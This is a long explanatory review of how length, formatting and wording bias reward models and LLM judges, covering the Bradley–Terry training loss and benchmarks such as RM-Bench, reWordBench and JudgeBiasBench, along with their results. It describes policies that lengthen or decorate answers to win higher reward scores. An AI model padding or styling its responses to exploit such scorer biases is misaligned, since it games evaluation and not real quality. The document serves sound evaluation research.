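# How wording, length and style sway reward models, and why multimodal research rarely measures it

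## What does a reward model do, and what does it mean for style to sway it?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and rates how good the response is, usually with a single number. Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use reward models in place of human judges, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer and no company can pay people to read every answer its system produces during training. Developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores for the remaining answers. Researchers call the language model that writes the responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

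### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert (2025) describes the usual set-up in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A paid worker chats with an AI system, sees two possible replies and marks which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale that also records how strong the preference is. Developers then mostly discard the strength and keep only which reply was preferred. Companies also gather choices from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown people two replies and asked them to pick one, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request and learns from which one the user selects. Human labels are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000), so many teams use another AI system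 to label the pairs, or build pairs automatically by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one.

The label "chosen" records only that one response was preferred over another. As Lambert points out, both may be correct, or both wrong. The label also doesn't record the reason for the preference, so a response chosen for its accuracy gets the same label as one chosen for its tidy layout.

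To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has some hidden strength, and that the stronger response wins more often but not always. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

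The function σ, called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score changes no probability, and a score of 4.5 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

Training then adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

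loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

The term inside the brackets is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The sigmoid converts this difference into the probability that the model assigns to the human choice, and the negative logarithm converts that probability into a penalty, which is small when the probability is near 1. If the two responses score the same, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin therefore have the most influence on its parameters during training.

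This formula has no term for truth or helpfulness. The model can lower its loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict the winner. If workers pick the longer response somewhat more than half the time, a model that adds a little to the score for length will, other things equal, fit the data better than one that does not.

Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. Workers grade each response on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and the model learns to predict these grades by minimising the squared error. The response's score is a weighted sum of the predicted grades.

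The standard measure of a reward model, however developers train it, is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it counts a lead of 0.01 in score the same as a lead of 5.

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty limits how far a flawed score can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the score's flaws.

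A simpler use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, doesn't change the policy. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, and the user receives the one that scores highest. In Lambert's example, four candidates score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is chosen. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, the method is called rejection sampling, and the policy learns to produce what the reward model favours. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also describes reward models as filters for choosing which machine-written examples enter a training set.

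Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so even a small bias can decide which response is chosen when the candidates are close in quality. This is often the case, since they all come from one policy answering one prompt.

### Scalar models, generative models and judges

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss is normally scalar, meaning it outputs a single number. To build one, developers take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into a score. Scoring is fast, but the score includes no explanation.

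A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and uses it to write an assessment of the response. The developers' software then extracts a score or verdict from that text. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, generative models take more computing time than scalar ones but typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both start from the same language model.

A judge can fill the same role as a reward model. It is a general language model, or a vision-language model if there are images, that receives instructions on how to assess responses and needs no special training. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat systems. The prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, but it also tells the judge not to let the length of the responses affect the verdict. These instructions are in tension because detail takes words,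 and the prompt gives no rule for distinguishing welcome detail from padding.

Reward models also differ in whether they score responses one at a time or compare two directly. If style sways the model, it changes the score in the first case and which response is chosen in the second.

### When images come in

Adding an image to the prompt barely changes the math. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) write the score as a function of an image, a question and an answer, and keep the Bradley–Terry loss and pairwise accuracy. Their model is a vision-language model with a scoring layer in place of the layer that predicts words.

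Adding an image changes how a right answer can be told from a wrong one. Whether "the dog is brown" is correct depends on the picture, so a sound multimodal reward model has to consider the picture and the sentence together. Its training data may not require this, however. Li and colleagues examined one data set whose makers had produced the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. The insertions often added descriptions unrelated to the question. A reward model can learn to give such wording lower scores and then rank the pairs correctly without the image. Li and colleagues call this kind of pattern a text-only shortcut. Like a preference for long answers, it relies on a regularity of wording that happens to predict the label.

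The response can also be an image. ImageReward and PickScore, two reward models from 2023, score a generated picture against the text prompt used to make it, and newer models do the same for video. Bullet points and word counts have no obvious equivalent in a picture, so a picture's style is harder to define.

### Substance, style and the two demands

Substance is what a response claims or does, which covers its correctness, completeness and safety. Style is how the response presents that substance through length, formatting, tone and wording. Many features of style are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length, as well as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the asterisks that produce bold type. A reward model has a style bias if its scores shift systematically with such features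 while the substance stays the same.

Style and substance are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Lambert prints answers from two versions of one model, Tülu 3, to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version without preference training gives four plain paragraphs, while the version with it gives a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels, and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert fairly describes the information in the two as similar, but the second answer also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which the first leaves out. In practice, changing the style tends to change some of the substance too. Some readers are surely not wrong to want the second version for some questions.

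A good reward model should lower its score when a small edit makes a response false, and keep the score about the same when an edit changes only the presentation. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, calls the corresponding failures "insensitivity to subtle content differences and susceptibility to stylistic bias".

Detecting errors and ignoring style are separate abilities, and a reward model can have one without the other. A model that gave every response the same score would be unaffected by style but useless. Another might catch every factual error and still add points for bold type. Ranking depends on the relative size of the two effects. A small bonus for length does little harm if errors lower the score a lot, but serious harm if they barely lower it.

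### Schrödinger's cat

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, opens with an example in which errors barely lower an answer's score. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box with a radioactive atom.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
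| The cat illustrates quantum superposition: it is both alive and dead until someone observes it | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The "entanglement" sentence plus a closing clause, "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" | No | 4.66 |

Superposition means that a system is in a combination of states at once, while entanglement means that the state of one particle is tied to the state of another. Superposition is the standard answer, and Liu, Yao and colleagues count entanglement as an error, though a physicist might quibble that the cat's fate is also tied to the atom's.

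The first two answers differ by one word, a mistake that lowers the score by 0.01. The second and third differ only by the closing clause, which adds almost no information about the cat but raises the score by 0.19, nineteen times the effect of the mistake.

If the scores lie on the Bradley–Terry scale, the sigmoid converts these gaps into preference probabilities. The correct answer's lead of 0.01 over the one-word error gives σ(0.01), or about 50.2%, and the long wrong answer's lead of 0.18 over the correct one gives σ(0.18), or about 54.5%. Both preferences are weak, but pairwise accuracy would count the first comparison as a success and the second as a failure, and best-of-N selection among the three would return the long wrong answer every time.

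These percentages are converted from score gaps and are not the model's own estimates. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes training the model to predict people's ratings of several attributes, rather than with the Bradley–Terry loss, and combining the predictions with weights fixed in advance. A gap of 0.18 therefore need not mean that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 54.5% of the time. The conversion does not affect the order of the three scores, but that order is a little awkward for the model's design. Lou and colleagues favor separate attributes partly because earlier work had found them useful for separating real helpfulness from mere length, yet here a few extra words still outweighed the error.

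Liu, Yao and colleagues chose their sentence about a cat to illustrate a fault, so it can't show how common the fault is. For text reward models, researchers have built tests that measure how far length, formatting and phrasing move scores, compared with how far real errors move them. The catalogue of benchmarks by Liu, Xu and colleagues has a category for robustness and bias in text reward models but none for multimodal ones, where the closest entry is a benchmark of judges that includes length bias among several other tasks. Reward models for images, video and speech learn from the same kind of human choices, through much the same loss, so why do researchers so rarely test them for the same fault?

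## How can a test separate style from substance?

To test a reward model, researchers need pairs of responses for which they already know the better one. An easy way to get them is to give the same question to a strong language model and a weak one, and label the strong model's answer "chosen". Early benchmarks often did this, as Liu, Yao and colleagues point out. The label is usually right, but strong models also tend to write longer answers with more formatting, so researchers can't tell from a high score whether the reward model detected quality or style. If the strong model wrote the longer answer in 80% of the pairs, a program that always picked the longer answer would be 80% accurate.

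Reward models can respond to cues much smaller than length. RewardBench (2024) includes maths problems in which the chosen answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the rejected answer always puts it under the heading "# Answer". *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) repeats this criticism of RewardBench and adds that scores on it are close to saturation, but still uses it because it remains popular.

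Researchers can separate style from quality in four ways. They can subtract the influence of style statistically, rewrite responses without changing their meaning, combine every style with both right and wrong answers, or select pairs in which style and label conflict.

### Adjusting for style by regression

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Its operators rank the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one strength β for each model instead of one score for each response. In August 2024 they introduced "style control", which adds style features to the formula:

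P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … ).

Each z measures the difference between the two answers in a countable feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, the operators divide the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then rescale the result. The regression estimates the weights γ and the strengths β together.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and A's answers are 600 words long while B's are 400. Without the rescaling, z is 200/1000, or 0.2. If the fitted weight for length is 1, length accounts for 0.2 of the gap. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to 55% of votes, which is the regression's estimate of A's win rate if both models wrote answers of equal length.

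The regression adjusts for style statistically, without rewriting any answers. It works well for a model that is both wordy and good overall, because that model's β captures its general quality. It works less well when a single answer is long because it covers more of the question. Length and completeness then rise together, and the regression attributes the effect of both to length. The formula also omits features that are hard to count, such as tone, unless somebody finds a way to measure them.

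The method is suited to ranking policies, but a researcher can also replace the human votes with a reward model's preferences and use the weights γ to estimate that model's style bias. It also works for conversations about images, because it needs only preferences and countable features.

### Rewriting while keeping the meaning

A more direct test takes one response, changes a single feature and scores both versions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and the average shift over many such pairs estimates the bias:

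style effect = average of [ r(x, restyled y) − r(x, original y) ].

The closing clause about Schrödinger's cat gives one such pair, with an effect of 0.19. But restyling can change how good a response is even when its meaning stays the same. Wu and colleagues give the example of wrapping a response in quotation marks, which doesn't change the claim but might deserve a lower score because it is ugly. For most changes, they therefore alter both responses in a pair and check only whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order.

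The reWordBench benchmark applies 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text or adding "and true is true" five times. Others imitate noise found in ordinary use. For example, a language model paraphrases the text, translation software translates it into Spanish and back five times, or a speech synthesiser reads it aloud and a recogniser transcribes the result. A third group targets particular domains, for instance by renaming the variables in a program or adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a pair.

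Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the leaders on RewardBench. The transformations consistently lowered the models' accuracy, and many of the harsher ones pushed it below 50%. The scalar model that did best on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model as a baseline for a remedy that trains on paraphrases. Its accuracy dropped from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by only about five points in each, so most of the drop came from more unusual changes.

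Rewriting a text can change its meaning. For back-translation, transcription and word deletion, Wu and colleagues required the original and the rewrite to score at least 0.7 for similarity on a model that compares sentences. But a rewrite that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" would probably pass that check, even though the two terms mean different things.

reWordBench is a good measure of how brittle a reward model is, but most of its transformations would also fail to reveal a steady preference for length, because they change both responses in the same way. For example, if a reward model adds half a point to every long answer, wrapping both answers in quotation marks leaves that half-point in place, and the ranking doesn't change.

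### Is the loss more than chance?

A rewrite can make a reward model much less confident in a right answer without reversing its ranking, so *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence. For each pair of responses, it records how far the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response drops after the rewrite. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

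A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the average drop in confidence. If a rewrite had no systematic effect, it would be as likely to raise confidence as to lower it, so flipping the sign of any drop at random should make no difference. The test repeats this random flipping B times and counts how many times, c, the test statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The test statistic is the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs, so an effect size of 0.2 over 129 pairs gives about 2.3.

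A reward model fails when the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size is above a tolerance the user sets. The framework also corrects for running many tests at once, which limits the expected share of false alarms.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models under ten kinds of change. Five affect the prompt, such as typos or a stray username, and five affect the responses. On chat, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, swapping in synonyms did so for 20, and lengthening the responses did so for only four. The low count for length is consistent with the blind spot of reWordBench, because this audit also changes both responses in a pair together.

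It is less clear that the translations and synonyms keep the substance fixed. Zang and colleagues introduce these rewrites as equivalent in meaning, but in discussing the results they write that the two "alter the semantic core of the response". If so, some of the lost confidence is justified. The risk is high in their chat pairs, where the right and wrong answers may differ by one key word that a loose synonym could blur.

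They also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once in clean conditions and once with perturbed prompts and responses. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse its perturbed policy did against its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation probably overstates how well the audit predicts policy performance, because they picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and trained the policies on the chat data they had used for the audit.

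### Crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench, the benchmark behind the example of the cat, varies style and correctness independently. For most of it a single model, GPT-4o, wrote both the right and the wrong answers, which removes the difference between strong and weak authors. The method of getting a wrong answer depends on the domain:

- **Chat.** A prompt with 23 worked examples led GPT-4o to insert a factual error into its own correct answer. Human annotators then checked that the original was correct and that the error was really there.
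- **Maths and code.** Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, checked them against known solutions or unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong.
- **Safety.** For harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers under instructions that made it refuse too readily. For harmful questions the right answer is a refusal, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the wrong answers. In these 284 pairs the two answers have different authors, so the old confound partly returns.

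The benchmark has 529 prompts in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat, according to its table of statistics (the text gives 183 for chat).

GPT-4o then restyled every answer. The most elaborate version is its normal output, which is detailed and formatted in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. Removing the formatting gives a detailed plain-text version, and summarising that gives a concise one. Each prompt then has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, so there are nine comparisons, and their accuracies form a 3×3 matrix.

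Consider an imaginary reward model that adds 1 point for correctness, 1 point for detail and another 0.5 for Markdown, and let the sigmoid of the total gap stand for the share of pairs it ranks correctly. A concise right answer against a detailed wrong one has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0, which gives 50%. The full matrix, in percent, is:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
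|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | 73.1 | 50.0 | 37.8 |
| **Right answer detailed** | 88.1 | 73.1 | 62.2 |
| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown** | 92.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style, and is 73.1%. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and is 87.4%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and is 50.0%. The overall average is 70.2%. A model that ignored style and added 0.86 points for correctness would score about 70% in every cell, so the overall average alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

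The imaginary model is close to the best real one of 2024. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and the leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so it usually scored the more elaborate wrong answer higher. The abstract gives 46.6% as the average, but in the results table it is the hard accuracy, and the average is 70.1%.

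SOLAR-10.7B had the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it favoured plainer answers. High accuracy on hard comparisons can therefore come from a bias towards brevity, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better sign of style bias. The gap was 42 points for the Skywork model and minus 12 for SOLAR. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, SOLAR also lost more confidence than any other model when both answers became longer or gained Markdown.

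Several things can spoil a crossed design. The difference in length between styles varies a lot by domain. In chat, right answers grow from an average of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise version to 351 in the detailed one, but in code they grow only from 503 to 628. Right and wrong answers in the same style also differ somewhat in length, with detailed wrong answers in chat averaging 406 tokens. Summaries also drop content, and because answers are checked for correctness before they are restyled, a summary might leave out the error that made an answer wrong.

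RM-Bench also covers only length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred code that came without any explanation, a bias their matrix can't show.

The RM-Bench paper also tests whether a better score on its benchmark predicts a better policy. It compares the scores of four reward models, trained on different preference data, with the maths, code and safety results of the four policies trained with them. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for RewardBench. This is encouraging but thin evidence, and the abstract's phrase "strongly correlates" overstates it. The p-value matches a sample of twelve points, presumably four models times three kinds of task, and points from the same model are not independent. The comparison also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code.

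### Giving the worse answer the better style

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which starts from response pairs with human labels and tests twelve biases. For the seven that concern the surface of a response, a language model removes a feature from the chosen response and adds it to the rejected one, changing as little else as it can. In the test of assertiveness, for example, it adds words like "undoubtedly" to the rejected response. Unlike a symmetrical rewrite, these opposite changes widen the difference in style within the pair.

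The seven surface features are length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. The other five tests don't rewrite the responses. Two change only the surrounding text: one claims that most people prefer the rejected response, and the other inserts a phrase of hesitation between the two responses. A third reverses the order, putting the rejected response first. The last two add a mention of the writer's gender or race to the start of the chosen response only. For biases other than length, Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs in which the rejected response was more than twice as long as the chosen one.

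They report a bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the change but wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the change).

Counting only judgments that were correct at first is meant to separate bias from a failure to spot factual mistakes in the original pair. Across 18 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference between two scalar reward models that had rates of 23.3% and 11.4%, because their accuracy on the original pairs was almost the same, at 83.1% and 83.0%.

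The low rates are harder to interpret because the formula counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. After the style edits, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B changed from right to wrong on 288 pairs, but from wrong to right on 243. The difference between the two numbers has a p-value of 0.056. A rate of about 11% may therefore reflect unstable verdicts on close pairs more than a preference for the inserted style. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the numbers were much further apart, at 1,087 and 118.

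The quality check adds a bias of its own. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged most of the altered pairs again, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which its verdict still matched the human label. This removes pairs in which the rewrite changed which response was better, but also pairs in which the style misled Gemini's judgment. The benchmark therefore probably understates any bias that Gemini shares with the judges under test.

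### Pairs in which people chose the plainer answer

The last design uses existing responses instead of rewriting them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, started with 140,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and kept single-turn English conversations that had a clear winner and no code. From these they sampled 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. They called this set Arena-StyleConflict.

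The responses are natural, which is an advantage over text that a language model has edited for the test. However, the responses in a pair can differ in substance as well as style, and choosing pairs by their label distorts the score. Imagine 1,000 pairs where, for each pair, 70% of people would prefer the longer response, perhaps because it is more complete. With one vote per pair, the shorter response wins in about 300 pairs, and only those enter the conflict set. A reward model that always agreed with the majority would score zero on them, while a program that always picked the shorter response would score 100%.

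A score below 50% on a conflict set therefore does not prove bias. The set is more useful for comparing one reward model before and after a correction, ideally alongside the pairs where style and label agree.

### RM-Bench scores since 2024

The best reward models now score much higher on RM-Bench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.6% easy, 96.9% normal and 93.5% hard for its strongest model, an average of 96.0%. The gap between easy and hard is down to about four points. The best reward models therefore no longer do worse than guessing on hard pairs, but ordinary ones still can. The baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on an earlier Skywork data set, has a hard accuracy of 42.4%.

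Two papers from 2026 also claim the top place. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report state-of-the-art results on RM-Bench for a judge that writes new criteria for each pair of responses. *RightDiff* reports an overall score of 76.1% and claims to surpass all open-source reward models, but its comparison omits the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

These comparisons need care because papers average the scores differently. Liu, Yao and colleagues give each of the four domains equal weight, while Liu, Miao and colleagues give each pair equal weight, so maths and safety count for more. For one small Skywork-Reward-V2 model, their domain results give a hard accuracy of 60.0% when averaged by pair but 54.9% when averaged by domain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists 59.7% for the same model, so it probably averages by pair too.

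The 76.1% score in *RightDiff* is an average of the domain scores. The best Skywork model's lead is too large for this difference in averaging to explain. Even if all its errors were in chat, the smallest domain, the average of its domain scores would be about 90%.

A high score on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee a good result on the other tests. Of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8 billion parameters, the one built on Llama has a hard accuracy of 86.5% and the one built on Qwen has 70.1%. Both have a sensitivity rate of 11.4% on JudgeBiasBench. In the chat audit by Zang and colleagues, the Llama model's confidence fell significantly under six of the ten changes, and the Qwen model's under only two.

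Liu, Miao and colleagues ran five other reward models on three of the tests before applying their correction. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, and the JudgeBiasBench column covers the seven surface biases after rewriting.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, by pair | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
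| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |

The small Skywork model comes first on two tests but second to last on the conflict pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward does best on the conflict pairs and worst on JudgeBiasBench. Its respectable accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs comes mostly from maths and safety. It ranks 66.8% of the hard maths pairs correctly, but only 19.1% of the hard chat pairs.

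## How strongly do length, formatting and wording move text reward models, and why?

Length was the first style bias that researchers measured in detail. In 2023 they found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores, often with little regard to content. Several newer models do the opposite, giving correct answers lower scores for being wordy. Bold type and lists still raise scores in most of the models tested. There is less evidence on jargon, vagueness and flattery, and the human judgements behind it are noisy.

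### Length in the reward models of 2023

The first studies used reward models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on data sets that developers have since replaced. The studies' methods are still useful, but their numbers are out of date.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained reward models on Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless replies and scored 4,000 responses. Longer responses tended to score higher. They call the relationship strong, but the rank correlations between length and score were only 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the underlying language model. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the responses by length and by score gave the same order.

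Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a closer link between length and score on three other data sets. In WebGPT, people rated long answers to general questions against each other. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model writes both replies and is told to make one of them unhelpful. When the reward models scored eight responses to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Policies trained with these models wrote longer responses, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

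Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting responses into 20-token bands and comparing the policy before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT responses after training were as short as the earlier ones, which left little to compare. In a variant that kept the policy closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%.

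They then trained policies without any reward model. The reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length L:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a response of 156 tokens scores 1, one of 78 tokens scores 0.5, and one of 312 tokens scores 0. Language models simulating human annotators then compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they chose the policy's response, so 50 means no improvement.

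| Data set | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight responses, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Stack | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| RLCD | 63 | 64 | 52 |

By this measure, the learned reward models did almost no better than a reward based only on length. A bias towards length in the simulated annotators may explain part of this, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the policy from repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to produce longer responses.

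### Newer models that penalise long answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, one experiment paired a correct solution with an incorrect one of similar length. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. Llama-3.1-8B also padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The reward model then ranked each version of the correct solution against the incorrect one. If length had no influence, its accuracy would be the same for both versions.

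| Reward model | Accuracy, correct answer concise (%) | Accuracy, correct answer verbose (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa favors longer solutions. It fails to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are equally long, but usually picks the correct one once padding has made it longer. The other four models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the data. Some of the lower scores are also deserved if the padding introduced mistakes, which Llama-3.1-8B could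 easily make because it is a small model.

The newer models do not simply favour short answers. On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, scores still rose with length for all five models, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the rest. One reason for the apparent conflict is that these correlations pool responses to different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may also be ones on which answers score well. When Fein and colleagues pooled 64 responses to each of several hundred everyday requests, the average size of the correlation was 0.32, but it fell to 0.10 when they compared only responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, and it is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, although the prompts and policies differ.

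What the extra text contains probably matters too. Long answers in ordinary use often contain more information, whereas the padded maths solutions repeat steps that were already clear.

Reward models from between these two periods still favoured longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four that were trained on an earlier Skywork data set. When a language model was told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, the reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of human annotators favoured it in only 33.7%.

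Prompted judges vary just as much. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges, all from 2025 or earlier, pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was truncated, every judge, including the two that did not reward padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

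### Bold type, lists, emojis and links

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because one can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 200 pairs for each feature by taking responses that contained it and removing it, then scored both versions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature scored higher, counting ties as half.

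| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a prompted judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B, which compares two responses | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which combines scores for several attributes | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

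Bold type has the most consistent effect. Even ArmoRM, which is nearly neutral on lists and emojis, scores the bold version higher in almost every pair. Zhang and colleagues attribute its near-neutrality to its separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness. The links column is harder to interpret as a style effect, because deleting a link can remove a source the reader might want.

Like pairwise accuracy, these win rates measure how often a feature raises the score, not by how much. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold type led GPT-4 to choose the response with worse content, so the effect is sometimes large enough to outweigh better content, but their win rates don't show how often this happens.

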